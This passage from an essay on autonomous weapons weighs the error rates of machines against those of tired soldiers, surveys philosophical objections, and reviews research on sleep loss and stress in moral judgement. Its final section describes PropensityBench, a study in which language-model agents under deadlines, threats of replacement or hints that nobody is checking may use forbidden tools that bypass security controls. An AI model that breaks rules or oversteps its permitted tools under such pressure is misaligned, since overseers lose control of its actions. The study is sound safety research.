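Some invented numbers help show what depends on the baseline. Suppose that tired soldiers wrongly kill 5 people per 100 engagements, rested soldiers 1.5, and a machine 2, and that tired soldiers fight 30% of the engagements. The table gives the number of wrongful killings in the time it now takes soldiers to fight 100 engagements.

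| Arrangement | Calculation | Wrongful killings |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 1.5 | 2.55 |
| Machines only | 1.00 × 2 | 2.00 |
| Machines in place of tired soldiers only | 0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Soldiers only, with the tired share cut to 10% | 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1.5 | 1.85 |
| Machines only, with twice as many engagements | 2 × 2 | 4.00 |

A force made up only of machines does better overall than the present force of tired and rested soldiers, although each machine does worse than a rested soldier. Over 10,000 engagements, the machines would spare 90 people whom tired soldiers would have killed, but they would kill 35 more people than rested soldiers would have. The families of those 35 could complain that the army had stopped using a safer option.

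Using machines only in place of tired soldiers avoids this and gives the lowest figure in the table, but the army would need a way to tell who is too tired to fight. The example also assumes the machine's error rate is the same everywhere. If soldiers are most tired during long battles in crowded cities, where machines would also be worst at identifying people, the machine's rate there could be well above 2. Using the machine would still be an improvement if its rate stayed below 5.

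If more rest cuts the share of engagements fought by tired soldiers to 10%, the total falls to 1.85 people wrongly killed per 100 engagements. That is better than the all-machine force's 2, and it requires no new technology. If t is the share that tired soldiers fight, soldiers alone wrongly kill 1.5 + 3.5t people per 100 engagements, which equals the machines' 2 when t is one seventh, or about 14%. An army that can get the tired share below that has no reason, on these numbers, to replace all its soldiers. We therefore can't conclude much from comparing machines with exhausted soldiers until we know whether the army could have let them sleep. Sometimes it can't, because resting soldiers takes either more soldiers or fewer operations, and a besieged garrison may be unable to arrange either. If the army also used machines for the 10% of engagements that tired soldiers would still fight, the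 total would fall to 1.55.

The last row shows how a lower error rate can go with more deaths. If machines doubled the number of engagements, wrongful killings would rise from the present 2.55 to 4.0. Any increase in engagements of more than 27.5% would cancel the benefit of switching to machines. One reason to expect an increase, given by Sparrow in *Robots and Respect*, is that governments resort to force more readily when it does not endanger their own troops. Dombrovszki borrows Bradley Strawser's reply that any advance in military technology can have this effect, and cites gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons among the examples. This shows that robots are not unique, but it does not reduce the number of additional deaths. Those deaths could still be justified if, for instance, the additional engagements stopped a massacre. The table counts only wrongful killings, not what the fighting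 achieved.

### Acting for the right reasons

The table also counts every wrongful killing equally and every lawful one as zero. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who also made the anti-codifiability argument, think this leaves out the reasons for a killing, which matter even when the machine makes no mistakes. Just war theory traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention as well as a just cause, and they extend the requirement of right intention to anyone who decides in battle whether a person lives or dies. They think acting for a reason requires something like a belief, or at least having a consideration in mind, and that a machine can have neither. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises the argument as one that would apply even to weapons whose moral decisions were just as good as ours.

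Purves and his colleagues support this view with two imaginary soldiers. The first, in a description Dombrovszki quotes at length, is a sociopath. He does not enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the harm an act would do as a reason not to do it. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without violating distinction or proportionality. The second soldier obeys the same rules, but he is a racist who kills the enemy because he hates their ethnic group. Neither man kills anyone unlawfully, yet most people would be reluctant to send either to war. Purves and his colleagues think sending a machine is objectionable for the same reason as sending the sociopath.

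This reluctance may have another source. It is hard to believe that a man who cares nothing for other people will keep obeying the rules when nobody is watching. We may still doubt him even though the example has us assume that he will. If his unreliability is what really worries us, a thoroughly tested machine might not have that defect.

The racist is also a poor comparison, because he acts for a bad reason and the machine acts for no reason. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reason but may not. Only idealised troops would be preferable to the weapon on this ground. The exhausted soldier looking up at the window is far from ideal. She may fire because she is frightened, because her patrol lost a man that morning,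 or for no reason she could give afterwards. A strict requirement to kill only for the right reasons would condemn much of what human soldiers do.

*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves and his colleagues confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. On this view, a racist who helps to repel an invasion is a bad man doing the right thing. Their answer is that a person's purpose can change what kind of act it is. In an example they take from other philosophers, giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving them to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. This is convincing for gifts, because much of the value of a gift lies in the thought behind it. It is less convincing for artillery, because the people under fire have much more interest in whether a shell hits them than in a gunner's reasons for holding his fire.

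Dombrovszki replies that soldiers act within a chain of command, so it may be enough for the commander to give the order with the right intention. He adds that the machine resembles the sociopath by design, since armies want a weapon that follows directions precisely and has no motives of its own. He also argues that driverless cars will sometimes have to decide who lives or dies. Purves and his colleagues had answered that cars have a peaceful purpose and will rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki thinks the difference in frequency is slight, because killing combatants is legitimate and only accidental killings of other people should count. But the objection Purves and his colleagues raise is about the reasons for every killing, including lawful ones, and a weapon would kill far more people than a car. They are also willing to accept that their argument may rule out some driverless cars.

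They call their objection a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. One of their examples is an improved landmine that can distinguish a soldier from a child. Because this mine chooses whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, it is open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. They accept that it would still be better at sparing civilians. It is strange that the feature that saves the child also counts against the mine, but this is tolerable if saving the child counts for more.

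They do not say how many extra lives saved would be enough, so we cannot tell whether they would accept the machines in the worked example. Their objection means a machine would have to be considerably better than soldiers.

### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow's objection in *Robots and Respect* starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he must be able to recognise this. Nagel used this requirement to explain the rules of war, not to forbid all killing. A soldier who checks whether the figure at the window is a combatant acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked, so she can show respect even if she then fires. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, so the respectful relationship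 between attacker and target seems to be missing. Its absence would wrong enemy soldiers as well as civilians, even if the machine never made a mistake.

Sparrow then considers the reply that if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the people it kills and the officer who sent it. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and when a soldier lays a mine, nothing has yet determined who its victim will be. If these weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why robots would not be. Sparrow notes that the comparison may instead make people more uncomfortable with mines and missiles. He adds that the more defenders praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe that it only carries out a commander's intention.

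Defenders also say that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the commander's tool, it is her means of killing, and we have to judge all of it, so carrying an ordinary missile does not make the robot an acceptable means.

Sparrow ultimately rests his case on convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people generally regard as respectful. The laws of war allow armies to kill enemies in horrible ways, but not to mutilate their corpses, because mutilation expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill. He concludes that using such robots also expresses contempt, and that a treaty should ban them, as treaties banned chemical weapons.

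If people are hostile because they believe that robots will shoot the wrong people, a robot that proved safer than soldiers might end their disapproval and, with it, Sparrow's objection. Even if the disapproval lasted, offending a widely shared feeling seems less serious than killing someone who could have lived.

Jenkins and Purves oppose autonomous weapons on other grounds, but in their response to *Robots and Respect* they call the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. They think that if an army is permitted to send soldiers, and would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, sending the machines is consistent with respect. In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow concedes that armies can use even anti-personnel mines defensively, in marked areas fenced off from civilians. So if some weapons are evil in themselves, the reason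 must be something other than an inability to spare civilians. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

Soldiers do not always show the respect that Nagel describes. A soldier who regards every civilian as an insurgent, as some troops in the 2006 survey did, does not ask whether the person at the window has a right to live. An exhausted soldier may be unable to give the question much thought. The respect argument favours an attentive soldier over a machine, but gives much less reason to prefer one who is enraged or barely awake.

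### Someone to answer for the dead

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It might do so because guarding them would take too many resources, or in revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed. This would be a war crime if a person did it, but Sparrow concludes that nobody could be held responsible for the robot's attack.

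The programmers may not be to blame if the robot attacks the wrong people, since they may have warned the army that it could. Robert Sparrow compares the programmers of a robot that learns from experience to parents whose children have grown up and left home. The commander can fairly be held responsible for a weapon that sometimes misses, as she is when a shell lands off target. But if the robot chooses its own targets, she does not control what it does, and the more it decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish her.

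The remaining candidate for blame is the robot itself. Sparrow thinks punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. If a robot could suffer like that, we would have to care about its destruction as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place. He compares robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control but are too young to bear the blame.

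A responsibility gap arises when no one can be held accountable for the harm a machine causes, and it would remain even if machines did less wrong than humans. According to a 2020 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the American military's National Defense University, machines may behave more ethically than humans in some conditions, but they still make mistakes, which may harm people without anyone being accountable. Sparrow argues that the least we owe our enemies is that someone can be held responsible for their deaths, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person was killed.

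Critics cannot easily combine this objection with the one about right reasons. The robot Sparrow imagines has something like desires and values of its own, which Purves and his colleagues explicitly reject. A machine with no reasons looks more like a tool, and its user can answer for it. Sparrow has also become more cautious in *Robots and Respect*, where he suspects that his 2007 argument depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy and says that some weapons in development probably have no agency at all.

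*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a case that supports this caution. On 6 July 2026, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded near Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, killing all three as they ran for shelter. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. Sparrow is less sure that the drone was fully autonomous. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, a Jacobin interview published in September 2026, he points out that a human had decided to attack gas cylinders and had chosen the petrol station.

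If Sparrow is right about those choices, there is little or no responsibility gap here. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, which also implies that someone may be guilty of it. The deaths do count against Dombrovszki's 2021 assumption that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and that a malfunction would harm only combatants.

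Sparrow told Jacobin that it is hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine, even though it can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle and may count vehicles so that the first mine explodes only when the whole column is in the minefield. He more easily sees a problem with something like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. The responsibility gap is therefore mainly an objection to weapons that would decide far more for themselves than the Zaporizhzhia drone did.

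Even then, somebody would have decided to use them. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. A commander may know that a machine wrongly kills 2 people per 100 engagements and still send it into a crowded street. She can answer for exposing people to that risk, even though she did not choose the victims. If the risk was reasonable and the machine performed as its tests had predicted, perhaps nobody is to blame for a particular death, as with some deaths that careful soldiers cause. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He also thinks it unfair to blame an officer for what she could not control, but it is less unfair if she knew the error rate and was free to refuse.

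Dombrovszki observes that driverless cars raise the same problem, but that philosophers try to solve it for cars, whereas with weapons they conclude that a ban is necessary. Purves and his colleagues also point to a "merit gap". If nobody deserves blame when a machine does wrong, perhaps nobody deserves praise when it does well. They wonder whether we think about such machines inconsistently, since few people worry about this second gap.

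In September 2026, Elke Schwarz wrote in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs) that nobody had yet closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for making a pledge in return, and sees it as a relation between persons in which the people an attack affects count as human beings, not data points. She complains that work on "responsible AI" is mostly about whether a system complies with the law, although what is lawful is not always ethical. Making an officer sign for the machine's error rate might satisfy a court and still leave a bereaved family without a real answer, whereas a soldier who had shot a woman holding a broom could at least tell the family what she thought she saw.

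That kind of answer has value, but the worked example shows that insisting on it could mean more wrongful deaths. Over 10,000 engagements, the present force would wrongly kill 255 people, and we can suppose that a soldier could answer for each of them. Machines would wrongly kill 200, perhaps with nobody to answer for any of them. Anyone who preferred the soldiers for this reason would have to accept another 55 deaths, and the families of those 55 would probably rather have had the machines. But the army in the example could also let its soldiers sleep more. They would then wrongly kill 185 people, fewer than the machines would, and a soldier could still answer for each death.

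## What lost sleep and stress do to human moral judgement

The worked example was based on the assumption that tired soldiers wrongly kill more than three times as many people as rested ones do. No experiment could measure that directly, so researchers have kept people awake or put them under stress and then given them moral dilemmas, plans to write or chances to cheat. Others have searched the records of courts and clinics for signs of tiredness. Arkin's case does not depend on this work, because the 2006 survey he cites is about anger and combat. But anyone who claims that machines would decide better than tired people needs to know how much tiredness impairs people's decisions.

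### Verdicts after a night or two awake

*The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (Killgore and colleagues, 2007) describes an early experiment at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. The researchers gave 26 healthy adults dilemmas when they were rested and again after 53 hours awake. The dilemmas were non-moral, impersonal or personal, the same three kinds that Koenigs and colleagues gave their brain-damaged patients. Without sleep, the participants took significantly longer over the personal dilemmas, which arouse the most emotion, but not over the others. Everyone took the rested test first, and practice usually makes people faster, so the delay probably reflects real difficulty in deciding.

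The participants completed a questionnaire on emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise and manage feelings. Sleep loss had less effect on high scorers' willingness to approve acts that went against their own moral beliefs. Some people may therefore resist the effects of sleep loss better than others, but 26 participants are too few to establish this.

Killgore warned that exhausted soldiers or paramedics might make different choices than they would when rested. But he said in a news release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the results did not suggest a decline in "morality" or in the quality of people's moral beliefs.

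One night without sleep appears to have even less effect on verdicts. Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments*, asked 48 students to judge 30 dilemmas after a night's sleep at home and another 30 after a night awake. After the night awake, the students were just as willing to accept moral violations, and they answered the impersonal dilemmas slightly faster, though the difference in speed was of borderline statistical significance.

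The soldier looking up at the window has been awake for thirty hours, so her sleep loss is closer to that of Tempesta's students than that of Killgore's volunteers. If someone fully described her situation and asked what she ought to do, she would probably give much the same answer as a rested colleague. But in the street she has to notice for herself that a family may live in the house, and written dilemmas don't test that ability.

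### The reasons people give and the problems they miss

Two Norwegian studies of officer cadets come closer to her position. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) had 71 naval and army cadets judge five dilemmas, both when rested and when short of sleep. They focused on the cadets' reasons more than their verdicts, and distinguished reasoning based on principles of justice, rules, and self-interest.

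When short of sleep, the cadets reasoned much less from principles and much more from rules. Self-interested reasoning rose only among the 24 cadets who had reasoned most from principles when rested, and did not change in the group as a whole. Those 24 also lost much of their ability to reason from principles. The 23 who had reasoned least from principles when rested showed no change.

Olsen and colleagues picked out those 24 by their rested scores, and people chosen for a high score on one test tend to score lower on the next, simply because some of them were lucky the first time. The same effect should have raised the scores of the bottom 23. Since their scores stayed level, lost sleep may have impaired their judgement as well. The results therefore don't establish that the best moral reasoners have the most to lose.

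Night work produced a similar but smaller shift in an experiment by Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), reported in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*. Thirty young adults, mostly students, worked simulated night shifts in a laboratory and took a moral reasoning test at 3:30 a.m. For each of five dilemmas, they rated the importance of twelve considerations. The score for principled reasoning was about 51 out of 100 in the daytime and 46 at night, while the score for reasoning from rules was 23 in the daytime and 27 at night. The score for self-interest again stayed about the same. The daytime test always came last, so practice may account for part of the difference.

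Whether a shift towards rules is a loss depends on the rules. The test comes from a theory of moral development that ranks principles above rules, so someone who rejects that ranking need not accept that the participants reasoned worse. An exhausted officer who falls back on "never fire on a hospital" may protect civilians better than one who tries to work out an exception. She would be more likely to go wrong in a case the rules do not cover, such as families sheltering in a closed school.

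The other Norwegian study avoids this dispute because it measured what officers overlooked. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, tested 62 first-year naval cadets before two simulated combat operations, once when rested and once after five days of sleeping about two and a half hours a day. Half of them did the rested exercise first, and the two exercises were a week apart.

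The crews received a briefing and had twenty minutes to plan. Each cadet then had ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might arise. Moral problems concerned distinction, proportionality, the use of minimum force or the treatment of prisoners. One typical answer was that the target data might not be good enough to tell enemies from local people. Three experts sorted and rated the answers without knowing which cadets had slept.

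The rested cadets foresaw 2.96 moral problems on average and the sleepless ones 2.02, almost a third fewer. The number of tactical problems they foresaw fell by a quarter, from 4.70 to 3.51. The experts also rated how likely and how serious each problem was, each on a scale from 1 to 3, so the highest possible total was 6. The average total for a moral problem fell from 5.15 to 4.48, but this could have been due to chance.

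Olsen and colleagues suggest that the exhausted cadets still listed the most obvious problems, such as how to limit civilian casualties, because training had made noticing them almost automatic. If so, the problems they missed were mostly less familiar ones. Belenky's artillery teams similarly went on calculating accurately after they had stopped checking what was at the coordinates. A tired officer may therefore sound competent while leaving something important out of her plan.

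The cadets' lists are the best evidence that lost sleep harms moral judgement, since forgetting that civilians may be present is a failure on any moral theory. But tactical foresight declined too, so the damage is not specifically moral. The researchers also did not measure how well the operations went, and sleepy cadets may simply have written less. *Battlefield ethics training*, an article on military field exercises, cites other research that links sleep loss with a weaker ability to recognise moral issues.

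Tired people may also classify what they see less accurately. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which 49 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did a categorisation task that relies on quick, gut-feeling decisions. Between two sessions, accuracy rose from 74% to 78.3% among the 28 cadets who slept and fell from 73.1% to 70.7% among the 21 who stayed awake. The decline was much larger among cadets who had switched from gut feeling to explicit rules. Todd Maddox, one of the researchers, believes soldiers use the same fast, gut-feeling process to tell an enemy from a civilian or a comrade.

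There is less evidence about misconduct. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, found few studies of ethical decisions, but it describes one in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites an anonymous survey of 679 American soldiers in Afghanistan that linked poor sleep to accidents and mistakes. It also cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies associated sleep loss with riskier decisions. The tasks included pumping up a virtual balloon for a reward, and people who take risks in such a task may not take similar risks with other people's lives.

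### A speech, a sum and a dilemma

Experiments often induce stress by making people perform in front of an audience. In-Mind's *How stress influences our morality* describes the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants have to speak in public and do difficult arithmetic. Researchers measure heart rate or the stress hormone cortisol to check that the test has caused stress.

*Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, Youssef and colleagues gave the test to 33 students in Trinidad and a harmless version to 32 others. The stressed students were less willing to harm one person to save several in personal dilemmas. Psychologists call this response more deontological, meaning that it follows a rule against harming people, as opposed to utilitarian.

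The arithmetic makes such results harder to interpret, because hard sums also use up attention. Li, Gao and Zhang (2022) therefore left it out in *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*. They told 26 students to prepare a speech about their own mental abilities to give in front of a camera and two experimenters, while 27 others recalled their last holiday. The students who expected to speak became much more anxious and made fewer utilitarian judgements, although they never had to give the speech.

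Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several may care more about the rule against harm, care less about the people who would be saved, or just prefer to do nothing. Researchers can separate these explanations with the CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in detail in *Beyond Trolleyology*. The model uses four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a foreign student has caught a contagious virus, and a hospital director must decide whether to give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In other versions, she will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine to travel home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus.

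| The proposed act | What the virus does to others | Best outcome overall | Moral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the drug | Kills children and old people | Act | Do not act |
| Give her the drug | Causes stomach cramps | Do not act | Do not act |
| Let her travel home | Causes stomach cramps | Act | Act |
| Let her travel home | Kills children and old people | Do not act | Act |

Someone who follows consequences will act in the first and third cases. Someone who follows norms will act in the third and fourth. A person who refuses all four has a general preference for inaction. From the pattern of answers, the model estimates C, the probability that consequences decide the answer; N, the probability that norms decide it if consequences do not; and I, the probability of choosing inaction if neither does. The chance that someone gives the drug when the virus is deadly is then

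C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

When the virus causes only cramps, the expression for the chance is the same but without the first C, so the difference between the two answers shows how much consequences matter.

Li, Gao, Zhao and colleagues applied the model to acute stress in *Deconfounding the effects of acute stress on abstract moral dilemma judgment* (2021). They randomly assigned 78 undergraduates to a stressed group or a control group. The stressed students were more sensitive to norms and had a stronger preference for inaction.

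Experiments on everyday choices between one's own interests and someone else's have given less consistent results. In one that Freitas and Osório review, stressed students with more cortisol made fewer altruistic choices in highly emotional situations. In another, with 50 men, higher cortisol was associated with more altruistic choices. Many of these experiments had only 20 to 30 people in each group, and the randomised trials in the review met an average of 38% of the standards on a quality checklist.

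Stress may also affect different people in opposite ways. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, gave participants a chance to cheat unnoticed. Stress made relatively dishonest people more dishonest and relatively honest people more honest, so an average across a whole platoon might hide both changes.

The kind of help someone needs may matter too. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* (Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which stress made people less willing to make an effort for others. But *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* reports two experiments in which people chose to help more often when they were short of time.

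A common explanation among psychologists for the shift towards rules has weaker evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. It holds that stress prevents the slower calculation that might override people's gut reactions against harm. *Intuitive deontology* (2025) combined 731 results from 139 studies and found that relying on intuition raised the odds of a deontological judgement by only 18%. If half of a group would follow the rule after thinking it over, about 54% would follow it on intuition.

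### Months of stress

Soldiers also live with stress for months at a time, and researchers cannot ethically impose that on anyone. In *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018) instead asked 197 Chinese students how stressed they had felt over the past month. The more stressed students were a little less willing to harm one person for the greater good, with a correlation of −0.16. When the researchers applied the CNI model, the more stressed half of the students had a stronger preference for inaction.

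The estimate of I was slightly higher for the more stressed half (0.47) than for the less stressed half (0.41). With the values of C and N that Zhang and colleagues found for the whole group, the more stressed half would make four or five fewer decisions to act in every hundred. Both estimates are below 0.5, so even the more stressed students leaned slightly towards action.

Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed the original data in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*. A weak association between stress and inaction remained when they reduced the students' ratings to yes or no, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used the full six-point scale. They argue that splitting people and answers into two groups makes false positives more likely. They also call the model's estimate of I, the general preference for inaction, unreliable because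 nobody has shown that people turn to this preference only after setting aside consequences and norms.

Zou and colleagues then repeated the study with 208 Chinese adults, having registered their plan in advance. They analysed the answers in four ways and found no effect of chronic stress in any of them. The correlation between chronic stress and willingness to harm one person for the greater good was 0.07, in the opposite direction from the original −0.16. Their own calculations show that the tests would often have missed a small effect, but with a sample of that size the true correlation probably lies between about −0.07 and 0.20, which excludes the original figure. Chronic stress might still affect students differently from older adults, but there is now little reason to believe in a general effect.

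This finding does not extend to acute stress, because Zou and colleagues excluded anyone who had recently been through an acutely stressful event. They also did not study people at war, and a month of patrols is very different from an ordinary month of money worries and family quarrels.

### Whether the change is for the worse

If acute stress does make people less willing to kill one person to save five, a utilitarian would say their judgement had got worse, while someone who believes that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits would say it had improved. The same disagreement arose over Koenigs and colleagues' patients, whose answers had shifted the other way. Dilemma experiments cannot settle it, and calling stressed people impaired because they give fewer utilitarian answers assumes that utilitarianism is correct.

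Whether a preference for inaction is good depends on the situation. The law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, so a soldier who is unsure is right to hold fire. But the same preference would have been disastrous in Hugh Thompson, who intervened to stop the killing at My Lai. Soldiers in battle may also have a different default from students in a laboratory. A student who rejects a proposed action does nothing, but a soldier who has practised returning fire hundreds of times may shoot before thinking. The students' caution is therefore not evidence that frightened soldiers shoot less.

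We can identify some ways that lost sleep and stress worsen moral judgement without deciding which moral theory is true. A person may reject her stressed decision once she is calm, which makes it worse by her own standards. Killgore's warning about exhausted soldiers suggests this test, although his experiment did not ask people which of their answers they stood by. A person may also overlook a fact that matters on every moral theory, as the sleepless naval cadets did. Anger can lead to similar errors, as when Baumann and DeSteno's angry participants mistook harmless objects for guns.

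Gawronski and Ng combined several studies and found that people who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to both consequences and moral norms, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.12. If tiredness or stress prevents reflection, it probably makes people slightly less attentive to both, rather than switching them from one moral theory to another.

### Judges before lunch and nurses on the telephone

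The most famous evidence about tired professionals comes from parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell gradually from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that making one decision after another had worn the judges out.

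*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used a simulation to show that judges who never tired could have produced much of the suspiciously large fall in favourable rulings before a meal. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals. If a judge with six minutes left before lunch puts off any case that looks long, the cases he does hear at the end of the session will mostly be short ones, and therefore refusals. The records would then show favourable rulings dropping sharply before the meal and recovering after it, even if every prisoner got the ruling he would have got at any other time. If tiredness did cause the fall, that would be an excellent reason to give the work to a machine.

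Later research on American courts has found less consistent effects. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found that judges in an Arkansas traffic court dismissed fewer cases late in arraignment sessions, where defendants first answer the charge, but the pattern did not hold generally. *Tired Judges*, a study of 284 bail hearings in New Jersey, found that fatigue limited one judge's engagement with the cases and affected bail amounts. With so few judges, one person's habits can be mistaken for a general effect of fatigue.

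Researchers have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such research looked for patterns in existing records without a plan registered in advance. Almost any pattern can then seem to show fatigue, since a tired doctor might prescribe more to end the appointment or less to avoid a risk. Patients who come in the evening may also have different illnesses from those who come in the morning.

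Andersson and colleagues designed a stricter test using Sweden's national medical advice line, where nurses decide how urgently each caller needs care. They first explored 203,100 decisions by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, and a journal then accepted their plan for the main test. One comparison used the hours when morning and afternoon shifts overlap, when each call went more or less at random to a nurse who had been working since the morning or one who had just arrived. The other compared calls before and after a break in a busy period.

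They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating and would rate cases as more urgent to be safe. Neither happened. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

This is much stronger evidence than the parole study, because the researchers committed to a prediction and cases were assigned mostly by chance. However, they did not check whether the nurses' ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The result weakens the case for replacing people who have only had a long day, but most of the nurses were partway through an ordinary shift, so it provides little evidence about soldiers who have not slept.

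### What rest, rotation and training can recover

The West Point experiment gives a rough idea of what an army could gain by sending rested soldiers. At the second session, cadets who had slept made errors 21.7% of the time, while those who had stayed awake made errors 29.3% of the time, about a third more. In the worked example, rested soldiers wrongly killed 1.5 people per 100 engagements. If tired soldiers did only a third worse, they would wrongly kill 2, as many as the machine. The machine would then be no better than tired soldiers and worse than rested ones.

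A categorisation task differs from deciding whether to shoot, and 53 hours awake or five days of broken sleep may do more damage than one missed night. Errors may also combine, as when a crew fails to foresee civilians and then misreads a figure at a window. But none of these experiments supports the threefold difference in the example, and anyone relying on a difference that large would need evidence from the field.

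Sleep probably restores much of the moral judgement that people lose without it. Half of Olsen's naval cadets did the exercise rested a week after doing it sleep-deprived, and the cadets as a whole did clearly better when rested. Sunde's participants had three nights of normal sleep before their daytime test. Neither study shows how quickly people recover, or whether a two-hour nap before a patrol would be enough. Rest may also be scarce for long periods. Olsen and colleagues cite a study in which officers on deployment slept only four hours a day for several months.

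Exhausted officers foresee fewer moral problems, so a crew that can't avoid losing sleep could list likely problems while rested and reread the list when tired. Arkin's governor uses the same idea when someone sets its limits before the mission, but a list leaves a person free to respond to what she finds. An officer who has slept could also review the plan. Better lighting is a more speculative remedy. Sunde and colleagues found that principled reasoning fell less under bluish light than under warm light, but the difference could have been due to chance.

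Drill probably protects familiar judgements best, but it will not prepare soldiers for problems nobody anticipated. The sleepless cadets still named the standard problems, and Olsen and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that well-practised skills survive lost sleep.

Fear needs a different remedy, because rested soldiers are also afraid under fire. *Battlefield ethics training* recommends putting ethical scenarios into high-intensity field exercises, so that soldiers practise these decisions under pressure as well as in a classroom. This is sensible, but the best results so far come from Warner's brigade, where soldiers discussed film clips for about an hour and later admitted to less misconduct. Nobody there tested whether the training still worked for soldiers who had gone two nights without sleep.

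## Whether machines are free of stress, tiredness and preconception

A machine would not need sleep to restore its judgement, as a soldier does. It has no stress hormones, no fear of death and no desire to avenge dead friends. If its programmers make it check an aircraft's altitude before every shot, it will do so at any hour and however many aircraft it has already checked, which makes it more dependable than the naval cadets who had lost sleep.

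These advantages are real, but fear and fatigue matter here because they lead to bad decisions, and a machine might make similar ones for other reasons. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which researchers can easily test by sending them text. Weapons mostly run on other kinds of software, so some of these findings may not apply to them. The best evidence about weapons comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system with a long combat record.

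### Deadlines and threats

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models break rules more often under pressure. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use software tools as well as write text. Each of 5,874 tasks could be done with either of two tools, one safe and one forbidden. For example, an agent that needed to read computer logs could use an approved method or bypass the security controls. The agent's instructions identified the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would do.

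The safe tool always returned an error, with a note that the fault was not the agent's. The agent then received up to twelve messages urging it to finish, each more insistent than the last, with the later ones coming from senior executives. In some tasks, the messages warned of a deadline, financial losses, a shortage of computing power or the agent's replacement. In others, they promised the agent more authority or hinted that nobody was checking.

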